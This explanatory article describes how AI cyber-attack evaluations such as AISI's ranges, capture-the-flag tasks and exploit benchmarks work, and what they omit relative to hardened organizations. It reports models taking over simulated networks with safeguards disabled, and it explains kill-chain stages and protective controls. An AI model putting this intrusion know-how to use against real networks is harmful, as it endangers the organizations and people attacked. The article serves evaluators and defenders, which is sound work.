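# AI cyber tests and the defenses of hardened organizations: what the tests leave out and how far to discount their results

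## What AI cyber tests measure and what a hardened organization adds

AI cyber evaluations test how well an AI model can break into computer systems. Model developers and government institutes run them, often shortly before a model's release. The testers give the model a puzzle, a flawed program or a simulated network to attack and record how far it gets. In 2026 several models took over whole simulated company networks without human help, but it is unclear how far such results apply to a target with better defenses than the simulation had. A hardened organization is one that combines layers of strong preventive controls with continuous monitoring and staff who respond to intrusions. The realism gap is the difference between the defenses in a test and those at a hardened organization.

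### The stages of an intrusion

Take a pump manufacturer with forty employees. The staff work on laptops, a file server holds shared documents, and a directory server checks everyone's password and permissions. A design server holds the drawings that a competitor would like to have. An attacker who wants those drawings usually goes through five stages:

1. Entry. The attacker gets onto a first machine, for instance with a password that a salesman typed into a fake login page.
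2. Gaining privileges. The salesman's account opens his mail and little else, so the attacker looks for administrator rights, through a software flaw or a password that a technician left on the laptop.
3. Moving between machines. With the technician's password the attacker logs in to the file server and then to the directory server, whose administrator controls every account in the company.
4. Reaching the objective. The attacker opens the design server and finds the drawings.
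5. Removing data. The attacker copies the drawings to a machine outside the company.

Security specialists call such a sequence a kill chain, a term that the defense company Lockheed Martin made popular. Real intrusions don't always follow the sequence, since attackers go back a stage when a route fails and saboteurs don't need to remove anything. It is still good enough for interpreting test results, because most tests cover only some of the stages.

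### Puzzles, exploit benchmarks and ranges

In a capture-the-flag challenge (CTF), the player connects to a vulnerable server and searches for a hidden string of characters, the flag. Only submitting the right string counts as success, so a program can grade thousands of attempts by comparing text. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk on the work of the UK AI Security Institute (the government body that tests advanced models), Ghanem (2025) described what this format leaves out. Most of the challenges run only on Linux servers. The network has at most a handful of machines, all visible to one another, with few false trails, and defensive monitoring is very rare. Players also publish their solutions online, so the solutions may be in a model's training data.

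CTFs are still used because they isolate single skills with little effort. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes the institute's suite of 95 such tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on the expert-level tasks, and both models completed a simulated attack on a whole enterprise.

Exploit benchmarks are closer to real software. The model receives a program with a known flaw and has to turn the flaw into a working attack. The attack succeeds if it has a specified effect on the program, such as crashing it or making it run the attacker's own code. Some benchmarks also require that the attack fail against the repaired version. A good score is solid evidence of technical skill, but the test covers only one step of an intrusion, typically part of entry or of gaining privileges, and it includes no company network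 for the attacker to cross.

A cyber range is a simulated network of machines on which people or models practise attacks. The UK institute, or AISI, builds its ranges from hosts, services and vulnerabilities arranged in a sequence that starts at initial network access, so the model does not have to break in. To succeed, the model must achieve an effect, such as control of a particular server, and this requires it to explore, backtrack and apply what it learned on one machine to another. Ghanem explained that attackers have many ways to get a first foothold and that AISI wanted to know what a model can do afterwards. The test also left out tricking employees inside the network.

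Most of these ranges have been static, meaning that no person or AI responds to the attacker during the run. AISI says they lack several features of real networks, including active defenders, defensive tooling and penalties for setting off alerts. At the pump manufacturer, this would be like an attacker trying passwords on the directory server all afternoon while nobody looks at the log. Ghanem thinks these features are missing because the people with the skills to build a realistic defended network are busy defending real ones. Commercial ranges are mostly designed to train humans, and they often steer the learner towards one particular vulnerability.

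### Five defenses that the tests mostly lack

The best-protected organizations add the following to the ordinary passwords, updates and antivirus software:

- A hardware root of trust is a chip or processor feature that holds keys or checks software and that ordinary software cannot alter. It obstructs the gaining of privileges, and any movement that depends on stolen keys, because malicious software on the laptop cannot simply copy a key out of the chip.
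- Segmentation divides a network into parts and allows only listed connections between them, and an air gap removes every network connection to less trusted networks. Both obstruct movement between machines.
- Multi-party authorization is a rule, enforced by the system, that a sensitive action needs approval from two or more people. It obstructs the attacker at the objective, where one stolen administrator account no longer suffices to release the drawings.
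- An egress limit restricts where, how fast or how much data may leave a network. It obstructs the removal of data and does nothing against an attacker who only wants to destroy it.
- A security operations center (SOC) is the team that watches alerts and responds to intrusions, and threat hunting is the search for intruders whom no alert has revealed. Such a team can obstruct every stage, provided that it notices the attacker in time.

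Only the last of these does much to prevent entry. Hardened organizations tend to plan for somebody getting in, so giving the attacker initial access in AISI's ranges arguably distorts the results less than leaving out all the defenses an intruder should face next.

### Who uses these defenses: RAND's five levels

Hardly any organization has all five at full strength, and "hardened" covers anything from a careful bank to an intelligence agency. The research organization RAND (2024) published a scale of security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report on how AI companies could keep thieves from copying a model's weights (the learned numbers that contain its abilities). RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, sorted attackers into five classes by resources, and defined five levels (SL1 to SL5) by the class of attacker that a system at each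 level should withstand. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers a system should thwart | Measures new at this level that bear on the five defenses |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Devices with a hardware root of trust; basic incident response |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate-effort or untargeted attacks | Hardware security keys for sensitive access; qualified security staff always available |
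| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Multi-party authorization; automated anomaly detection; decoy systems that expose intruders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-level groups | Isolated storage for the weights; hardware-enforced limits on output rate |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for the weights |

An ordinary test range without defensive tooling or responders falls short even of SL1, the lowest of RAND's security levels, which includes commercial endpoint security (protective software on each machine) and basic incident response. Some defenses are also much more common than others, since a root of trust comes with modern devices while an output limit built into hardware is meant for organizations that expect attacks by a foreign intelligence service.

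RAND's levels are based on expert judgment, and the experts agreed less as the levels rose. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about limits on output rate, one of the five defenses above, which some called extremely useful and cheap in practice and others called ineffective and ruinous for normal work. The experts rated the feasibility of 38 attack methods from 1 to 5, but RAND told them to assume that the victim was an average technology company at about SL1, with a stronger defense only where the method targets that defense. The ratings therefore cannot be used as success rates against an SL4 organization.

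In 2024 RAND considered SL5, the top security level, out of reach, and work since then has mostly tried to change that. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for defending against an attacker with the equivalent of a thousand skilled people, several years and up to a billion dollars. It requires an air-gapped network with inner enclaves for the weights, a physical cap on the bandwidth that leaves each enclave, approval by two people for critical operations, and AI chips with their own root of trust. The draft is a plan for 2028 or 2029, and Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that current commercial chips do not meet its requirements. In IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led the RAND report, has called for a national effort towards the same goal.

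*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's own scale to research know-how, defining five parallel levels and counting 44 methods of attack. Model weights can fill terabytes, so a cap on outgoing data can delay their theft for a long time. The same cap is less useful for protecting an algorithmic insight, which may fit in a few lines of code or a short conversation. For insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely chiefly on compartmentalization, which means keeping the complete insight away from most people and machines.

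There is little public information on how secure organizations are today. The newsletter essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading AI companies at roughly SL3, but this is an outside estimate, not an audit. Companies also use the scale in their own policies. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a "Security Level 2+" for misuse risks, which is RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. So a "hardened organization" in the AI industry today is probably around SL3, and the isolated networks of SL5 are still mostly plans there.

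### Construct validity

Psychologists can't measure anxiety or intelligence directly, so they need an argument that a test score reflects the trait itself. In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the form of that argument and called it construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. No single observation can establish this, so the evidence has to come from how the score relates to many others. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) links two checks to Cronbach and Meehl's paper. Scores on tests of the same ability should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and they should do so more closely than scores on tests of different abilities (discriminant validity).

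The first check is weaker than it looks for cyber tests. If neither CTFs nor ranges include a defender, agreement between their scores is no evidence of how an AI would perform against one.

Samuel Messick, a later theorist of testing, described two ways a test can fail to be valid. It can leave out part of what it claims to measure, as a driving test in an empty car park does. He called this construct underrepresentation. Its scores can also depend on something irrelevant, as when a written driving exam in difficult prose puts poor readers at a disadvantage. Both faults occur in cyber tests. A static range underrepresents the ability to attack a company because it doesn't test staying unnoticed, which is a large part of that ability. A CTF with a published solution has the second fault, because a model can score well by remembering the solution.

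Tests can also understate a model's ability, because a clumsy output format or a small budget can make a capable model fail. AISI capped its range runs at 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), found that Mythos Preview kept improving up to the cap, and expected further gains beyond it. A range result can therefore understate what the model could do in that range and still overstate what it would do against a better-defended network.

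*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed language-model benchmarks of every kind. The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences up to 2024, narrowed them down by keyword and then by inclusion criteria, and had 29 expert reviewers code the remaining 445. The most relevant finding here is that 31.2% of those papers compared their results with a more realistic setting. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. 78.2% of the papers defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of the definitions were contested. 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

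These numbers describe benchmark papers in general, not cyber tests specifically, and the 2026 ranges came too late to be included in Bean and colleagues' sample. Two reviewers who coded the same paper also agreed only moderately (a chance-corrected score of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement). The review is still useful as a base rate. Benchmark scores commonly appear without a validity argument, and the reader then has to supply one.

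### From a range to a hardened target

AISI has been fairly cautious in interpreting its own results. After Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, a simulated company network, AISI concluded that the model could attack at least "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had access. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* quotes AISI as saying that it "cannot say for sure" about well-defended systems. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre was also cautious in December 2026, after two OpenAI models had compromised Zero Energy, a range that was hardened but had no SOC. It warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

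Suppose a model completes a static range in nine runs out of ten. This is good evidence about similar ranges, and decent evidence about the pump manufacturer if its network is flat and nobody watches the alerts. For an organization at SL3 or SL4, the result is a starting point. Someone still has to establish which of the target's defenses the range lacked, whether the model's route would have run into them, and how likely the model was to get past each one without being stopped. The range doesn't measure that likelihood. It would be a guess to assume it is zero because the defense has a good reputation, or one because the model did well elsewhere.

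## How to check which defenses a test contained

A published result usually consists of a success rate and a short description of the network. The information that matters for a hardened target tends to come further down, among the caveats. Eight questions recover most of it:

1. Where did the model start, and with what tools and help?
2. What did it have to achieve?
3. Did the designers plant a route to the objective?
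4. Which controls did the network have?
5. Were those controls switched on?
6. What did an alert lead to?
7. How old were the security patches?
8. Where did the finished network depart from its design?

### Three ranges and their results

Three of AISI's ranges suit this exercise, partly because AISI itself reports many of their shortcomings. The Last Ones is a company network with a 32-step attack, from first reconnaissance to takeover of the whole network, that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Cooling Tower has seven steps and focuses on operational technology (OT), the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and valves. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gave results for both in April 2026. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* covered both again in May, after AISI received a newer checkpoint (a later saved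 version) of the same Anthropic model.

Zero Energy is more recent and much harder. AISI published the results on 1 December 2026 in the blog post *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* and the technical report *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*. The range imitates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the American security company SpecterOps, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security architecture.

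The company's Windows accounts are in three separate Active Directory forests. Active Directory is Microsoft's software for managing accounts and permissions, the job that the directory server does at the pump manufacturer. A forest is a self-contained installation of it, and an administrator of one forest has no automatic rights in another. Zero Energy has one forest for the corporate side, one for management, and one for research and development, so an attacker who takes over the corporate forest is still outside the research forest. Help Net Security lists further protections:

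- single sign-on, meaning one central login for many services
- a dedicated workstation for privileged administration, which keeps administrators' passwords off ordinary laptops
- signed or encrypted internal traffic, which makes it harder to tamper with messages between machines
- endpoint protection

| Range | Published | Model | Runs solved | Median time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | |
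| The Last Ones | May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | |
| Cooling Tower | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | None | |
| Cooling Tower | May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 | |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours, $429 |
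| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

The results exclude one more GPT-6 Astra run, which an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Excluded runs are worth looking for in any result. This one hardly matters, because counting it as a failure would still leave 11 successes in 12 runs. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

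With only ten runs per model, the success rates are imprecise. Three successes in ten give an exact 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%, so the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be luck. Twelve successes in twelve runs put the true rate above roughly 74%, but only for this one network. All twelve runs attacked the same machines with the same mistakes in them, so more runs there would not show how often the model succeeds against other hardened networks.

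### The starting position

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower start after the break-in, so their success rates apply to an attacker who already controls a computer inside the organization, such as a salesman's laptop at a pump manufacturer.

In Zero Energy, AISI meant the model to compromise some outward-facing machines before it could reach the internal servers. The model received a machine running Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with hacking tools, and a network connection, but no login for the company's accounts. An error in the range's router let the model reach the internal servers without that first stage, so the Zero Energy results also describe an attacker who is already inside the network.

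For an organization whose main strength is keeping attackers out, a result of this kind covers only what happens after entry, so someone has to estimate the chance of entry separately. The result applies more directly to an organization that already plans for intruders or worries about a dishonest employee.

The starting position also includes whether the model's safeguards were on. AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards, which are the trained refusals and filters that block such work in the public versions. The Zero Energy results therefore apply to an attacker who has the model without its safeguards, for example by stealing the weights or finding a reliable way around the refusals, and not to an ordinary OpenAI customer.

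Other conditions made the test harder for the models. They had no internet connection, so they couldn't look up documentation or download a missing tool. They received only the objective, and nobody guided them during the run. AISI pointed out that a human guide, a larger budget or better scaffolding (the software through which a model runs tools and keeps notes) could each have improved the results. Diario TI reports that AISI regards its findings as a lower bound on what the models can do. That seems right for this network, but it doesn't mean the models would do at least as well in one with more defenses.

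### The objective

AISI describes the end of The Last Ones as full network takeover. In Zero Energy, the objective was administrative control of the Windows systems in the research domain, and the proof was the NT hash of that domain's built-in Administrator account. Windows stores each password as a hash, a scrambled value computed from it, and an attacker who has the Administrator's hash can generally act as the Administrator.

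At the pump manufacturer, that would effectively give the attacker the drawings. At an organization with multi-party authorization and egress limits, the attacker would still need a second person to approve access to the data, and would then have to get the data out of the network. AISI's test didn't require the models to copy research files out of Zero Energy or to remain there unnoticed. Help Net Security lists this narrow goal among AISI's own caveats.

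AISI also counts completed steps in The Last Ones. In April, Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. The steps differ in difficulty, and an attacker who stops at step 22 doesn't control the network, so completing 22 steps isn't equivalent to completing two thirds of an intrusion. Step counts are useful for comparing models and finding where they get stuck.

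Cooling Tower is an example of the second use. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, but AISI explained that the model had got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections, so the failure was little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. A month later the newer checkpoint completed the range in three of ten attempts. Before using a failure as evidence that a defense works, a reader should check that the model reached the defense.

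### Planted and unplanted routes

Designers often place weaknesses in a range so that together they form a route to the target. AISI did this in The Last Ones, and Cooling Tower is also a set sequence of steps. Failure on such a range is informative because the planted route guarantees that a good enough attacker would have got through. Success is weaker evidence that the attacker could breach a carefully run network, where nobody has arranged the weaknesses to fit together.

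A planted route can also lead around the strongest defenses. Suppose the pump manufacturer's design server is behind a strict firewall, and the test's designers have left the technician's password on the one machine that the firewall lets through. The network diagram shows a firewall, but the model never has to defeat it. A list of the controls in a range is therefore useful only alongside a description of the route.

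In Zero Energy, AISI and SpecterOps tried to build a network with no route to the objective. They modelled the likely threats and put the design through a security review, in which the NCSC found no complete path, according to Diario TI. Because no route was planted, a failure would have been ambiguous, since there might have been nothing to find, but a success is strong evidence that the model can find what careful reviewers overlook. The two Astra models' success also showed that a route had existed when the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed to find one.

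AISI observed the Astra models forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. The models drew on protocol analysis, operating-system internals and cryptography. AISI had not seen this kind of behavior in its earlier ranges. Engadget reports that AISI had also predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on its first attempt. Hardened organizations typically rely on the same sort of design review for confidence in their own networks, so the result should lower that confidence somewhat, even if they have defenses that Zero Energy lacked.

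The makeup of the unplanted route still matters. It can consist of configuration mistakes, known flaws that nobody has patched, or flaws that even the software's maker doesn't know about. A configuration mistake is specific to one network, but an unknown flaw in Windows would also be present at the target, however carefully its staff had configured everything. When a test report describes the route, a reader should sort its steps into these three kinds before drawing any conclusion about another network.

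### Controls, settings and alerts

Checking a test's controls works better when the reader starts from the target organization's list of defenses. Readers usually start from the test's list and judge whether it sounds thorough, so they don't notice what is missing. For example, someone defending an AI company at RAND's SL3 would look for multi-party authorization in Zero Energy and might accept its dedicated administration workstation as close enough. But the workstation only restricts where an administrator works from, so one administrator can still do everything alone.

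The next step is to check whether each control was running. AISI turned off virtualization-based security on Zero Energy's Windows machines, including Credential Guard, which uses processor features to keep login secrets away from the rest of the operating system. AISI did this because the range's computers are virtual machines, and the protection didn't work well inside them. Other testers will probably have the same problem, since defenses that depend on real hardware are among the hardest to reproduce on virtual machines. So readers should expect test ranges to lack hardware-based protection unless the testers report that it was running.

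The omission matters here because the objective was itself a login secret. The models might still have succeeded with Credential Guard on, since they had time to look for another route. Determining whether the route they took depended on the missing protection requires examining the individual steps.

A control can also run without blocking anything. Many organizations first set new protective software only to record suspicious activity, so that it doesn't interrupt legitimate work, and some never change the setting. If a test report mentions endpoint protection, the useful details are whether the software could block actions and whether it blocked any during the runs.

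Ranges differ in what happens after an alert. The alert may go into a log that nobody reads, software may stop the suspicious program automatically, or a staff member may disconnect the machine, reset the passwords and search for whatever else the intruder touched. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower are at the lenient end because AISI did not penalize actions that would set off alerts. Zero Energy had automated endpoint protection, but no SOC and no human or AI that responded to incidents. If the software blocked an Astra model's attempt, the model could therefore try something else until its budget ran out.

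If a test had no responder, a successful attack is evidence only about the preventive controls. The attack's duration isn't enough to show whether defenders would have noticed it. GPT-6 Astra's median of 42.6 hours would span five eight-hour shifts at a SOC, but an attack's speed doesn't determine how noisy it is. To estimate the chance of detection, a reader needs to know which alerts the attack would have raised and how soon somebody would have acted on them.

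### Patch date

A range stops receiving security patches when its designers freeze it. Freezing keeps results comparable, because a model tested in November faces the same machines as one tested in September. But it also makes the range easier to attack over time, at least for anyone who knows about the flaws found since the freeze.

Diario TI reports that Zero Energy had patches from before September 2026 and that AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. The machines were therefore at least ten weeks out of date. The NCSC now advises organizations to patch vulnerabilities within hours.

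How much this matters depends on the route the models took. If they used a flaw that Microsoft repaired in September or later, a well-maintained target would have had the fix before the test. If they used a weakness in the network's setup, or a flaw that nobody had repaired, the patch date makes no difference. Without an internet connection, the models could know about recent flaws only from their training or by finding them independently, which also limits how much the delay helped them. A ten-week delay is modest for an ordinary company but long for a hardened organization.

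### Departures from the design

Published descriptions of a range tend to follow its design, and the finished range may differ. The difference was large in Zero Energy, where a misconfigured router let the models send traffic that appeared to come from inside the network. They could then reach protected internal services and the domain controllers (the servers that check Windows logins) from their starting machine without first compromising the outward-facing hosts, though they still had no passwords. AISI's review had missed the error, according to Diario TI.

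Mathur quotes AISI's statement that, because of the error, the model began "from a position of assumed compromise". Security testers deliberately start from this position when they want to know what an intruder could do after breaking in. The result is therefore still valid, but it leaves out the first part of the attack and provides no evidence that the models could have entered this network from outside.

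Real networks have misconfigured routers too, and finding one is part of an attacker's job. AISI, SpecterOps and the NCSC are no less careful than the average IT department, so an ordinary organization could make the same mistake. But a hardened organization has had years of operation, audits and staged attacks in which to discover it, while a range is a new network that has never been in use. The error affected every run, so nobody knows how often the models would have succeeded without it. AISI plans to correct it in future versions. Until there are results from a corrected range, it is safest to read Zero Energy as a test of an attacker who already had a network position inside but no account.

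Some departures from real life were intentional. Zero Energy is small and has no cloud services, no real users and none of the forgotten old systems that large organizations accumulate. These differences make an attack easier in some ways and harder in others. Old systems and busy employees give an attacker more opportunities, and the NCSC noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. But employees can also notice that something is wrong, and a large network takes longer to explore. The lack of cloud services mainly limits which organizations the result applies to. AISI says that most organizations rely on cloud identity providers and cloud-based security tools, so the result is weak evidence that a company using such a provider for logins is either vulnerable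 or safe.

### The five defenses by range

The table shows which of the five defenses of a hardened organization each of the three ranges had. "Partial" means the range had the defense in a weakened or incomplete form. "Not reported" means the sources for that range don't mention the defense. Those sources are the abstract and press accounts of the technical report for Zero Energy, and AISI's April and May posts for the other two ranges. Readers whose decision depends on a "Not reported" cell can check the full technical report or ask AISI.

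| Defense | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware root of trust | Not reported | Not reported | Absent: virtualization-based security off |
| Segmentation or air gap | Not reported | Not reported | Partial: internal services protected, but reachable through the router error |
| Multi-party authorization | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Egress limit | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported; the objective required no removal of data |
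| SOC and threat hunting | Absent | Absent | Absent: automated endpoint protection only |

Some of these marks involve judgment. AISI built The Last Ones as a first step towards measuring attacks that cross several network segments, so the range presumably has more than one. But segmentation as used here also requires rules about which connections are allowed, and AISI's posts don't describe any. For Zero Energy, "absent" in the first row refers to the processor-based protection of Windows logins. The machines may have had some other hardware protection that descriptions of the test leave out. The three forests usefully separate accounts and administrator rights, but they don't by themselves prevent one machine from connecting to another.

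An air gap at a real target would separate the attacker from the systems it wants to reach. AISI cut the range off from the internet, but the attacker was on a machine connected to the range, so the missing internet connection does not count as an air gap.

None of the fifteen cells is marked "present". Most of the unreported defenses were probably absent from The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, since AISI calls both networks small and undefended. The unreported cells for Zero Energy are more of a problem. A success is no evidence that the model can get past an unreported control, so a careful reader will treat that control as absent when judging what the test demonstrated. But if the control was present, this assumption makes the model look weaker than it is and the discount too large. It is better to work out the conclusion under both assumptions and see whether it changes.

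Secondary accounts are an unreliable basis for such a table. Mathur reports AISI's run counts and the starting position correctly, but opens the article by describing Zero Energy as an attack on a "small, weakly defended company network", which is AISI's description of The Last Ones. A reader who relied on this would considerably underrate the Zero Energy result.

### Two meanings of "hardened"

Both AISI and OpenAI use the word "hardened" in their assessments of GPT-6 Astra, but they apply it to different things. AISI concluded that the newest models can compromise a "simulated, hardened enterprise network with no known attack path", as quoted by Infosecurity Magazine. Here "hardened" describes how administrators had set up the network: separate forests, a special workstation, signed traffic and protective software. System administrators have long used the word this way, to mean closing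 the entry points that a default installation leaves open, and it doesn't imply that anyone is monitoring the network.

OpenAI uses the word "hardened" in its Preparedness Framework, the policy that determines which safeguards a model needs before release. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish "against hardened targets" when given only a general goal. *Path to Astra* (2026) repeats both conditions. OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra met the threshold.

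The evidence in that announcement is about individual pieces of software. Astra scored 100% on the exploit benchmark ExploitBench. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the benchmark's flaws in training, so it assembled 20 more recent ones from V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox, which isolates web pages from the rest of the computer, and ran commands on the machine. It also went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

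This is strong evidence for the first condition, at least if a browser and an operating system can represent many critical systems, which is plausible because so many organizations use the same few browsers and operating systems. It is much weaker evidence for the second. An end-to-end attack on a hardened target would involve moving through a network, reaching an objective and possibly dealing with defenders, and the announcement describes no such test. OpenAI didn't need one, because meeting either condition is enough. But a reader who knows only that Astra is "Critical", and that the definition mentions attacks on hardened targets, may well believe that OpenAI has demonstrated such attacks.

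Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, grades its challenges by difficulty. Its FrontierCyber tests use real software and hardware without planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model had some success in the Easy, Medium and Hard classes but solved no challenge in the top class, Elite. A difficulty class, like the word "hardened", is hard to apply to a particular company because it doesn't identify the defenses the model faced.

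All three findings can be true of the same model. They seem to conflict only if readers treat security as a single property that a system either has or lacks. That mistake can lead them to overestimate or underestimate the threat. A board member who hears that Astra exploited a hardened browser and took over a hardened network might conclude that it can defeat a hardened organization. Her colleague, who has read that Astra solved no Elite challenge, might consider the company safe because it has spent heavily on hardening, even though its defenses may be much closer to Zero Energy's than to anything in the Elite class.

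Readers can replace the word "hardened" with the answers to the eight questions. "GPT-6.2 Astra compromised a hardened company network" then becomes "With its safeguards disabled and a position inside the network, GPT-6.2 Astra obtained the research administrator's password hash in all twelve runs. The network had three forests, an administration workstation and automated endpoint protection, but its patches were at least ten weeks old, Credential Guard was off, and nobody responded to alerts." The result is still alarming for the many companies whose networks are no better defended. But a company with a staffed SOC and login keys held in hardware has two defenses that the test did not include.

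## Hardware-protected keys and multi-party authorization

An attacker who steals a password or a key file can usually use it from any computer for as long as it stays valid. Hardware roots of trust prevent this by keeping the key in a chip, so that software can use the key through the chip but can't copy it. Multi-party authorization addresses the risk that one stolen account may be enough to do something disastrous. Neither stops every attack, and how much either would have changed a test result depends on what the attacker needed at the step it would have protected.

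### Measured boot and remote attestation

When a computer starts, a small program in its firmware loads a larger one, and so on until the operating system is running. Malware in one of the early programs can hide from everything that loads later. Measured boot uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which is either a security chip or an equivalent function in the computer's firmware, to make such tampering detectable.

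Before each program starts the next one, it computes a hash of that program, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the program changes. The TPM then combines the fingerprint with the value already in one of its registers:

new value = H(old value ‖ fingerprint)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data. Software can't set the register to an arbitrary value, so malware that loads partway through start-up can't restore the value a clean start would have produced. Measured boot only keeps a record, while a separate feature, Secure Boot, blocks start-up programs that lack an approved signature.

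Remote attestation lets another computer check the record:

1. A server sends the laptop a random number, so that an attacker can't reuse an old answer.
2. The TPM signs the number and the register values with a key that never leaves the chip.
3. The server verifies the signature and compares the values with those of an approved configuration.
4. If they match, the server admits the laptop to the network or sends it a key.

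At the pump manufacturer, attestation would keep out an attacker who has the salesman's password but works from another computer. It would also expose malware in the laptop's start-up programs, but not an attacker who broke in through the mail program an hour after a clean start, because the registers would still hold the right values.

Measured boot alone would probably have changed little in AISI's ranges, where the models attacked machines that were already running. Attestation could have mattered more in Zero Energy, where the models worked from a Kali Linux machine that no company would have approved. They would have had to take over an approved machine first. But attestation only works if every internal service requires it, and many Windows services accept a connection from any machine that can reach them.

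### Keys that stay in the hardware

A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that creates keys inside itself and uses them on request. Suppose the pump manufacturer signs its software updates, and its pumps reject updates without a valid signature. If the signing key is a file on the build server, an attacker can copy it and sign malicious updates for years.

Even with the key in an HSM, an attacker who controls the build server can get a malicious update signed, because the server has permission to request signatures. The attacker loses this ability when staff disconnect the server, and every request can leave a log entry. The HSM is therefore valuable against someone who wants to forge signatures for years, but by itself it does little to stop a saboteur who needs only one signature.

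An HSM also can't protect a private key that someone can calculate from public information. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that what AI companies had discovered, together with possible progress in quantum computing, seriously threatens the systems that keep important information secure, according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*. That warning is too general to lower confidence in a particular HSM, but it is a reason to find out which algorithms the device uses and how quickly the organization could replace them.

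Security keys apply the same idea to people's logins. A security key is a small device that creates a separate pair of cryptographic keys for each website and gives the site only the public half. At login, the site sends a random challenge, the browser adds the address of the page the user is on, and the device signs both. If the user is on a fake login page, the signed data contains the wrong address and the real site rejects it. Google told the journalist Brian Krebs in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since early 2017, when it began requiring these devices.

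Security keys therefore block the kind of entry that began the attack on the pump manufacturer. They do much less once an attacker controls the laptop. After a login, the site gives the browser a session token, a temporary pass that saves the user from signing in again on every page. Malware can copy this token or use the open browser. Account recovery is another weak point, since a technician may register a new device for an attacker who calls and claims to have lost the old one.

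After Zero Energy, the NCSC advised using passkeys where possible, Help Net Security reports. Passkeys use the same method as security keys, but some sync between a user's devices through a cloud account. A company that says it uses passkeys may therefore not have keys bound to one piece of hardware.

### Confidential computing and physical attacks on it

Data is normally readable in a computer's memory while a program works on it, even if the disk is encrypted. Anyone who controls the underlying machine, such as a cloud provider's administrator, can read it. In confidential computing, the processor encrypts the memory of a program or a virtual machine with a key that stays inside the processor. A customer sends the decryption key for the data only after using attestation to check that the expected program is running in a protected environment.

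Memory encryption stops an intruder who has taken over the host system from reading the data in memory, but it doesn't repair flaws in the protected program. If an AI company runs a model in encrypted memory and the program that answers users has a flaw that leaks files, an attacker can still exploit that flaw through ordinary requests.

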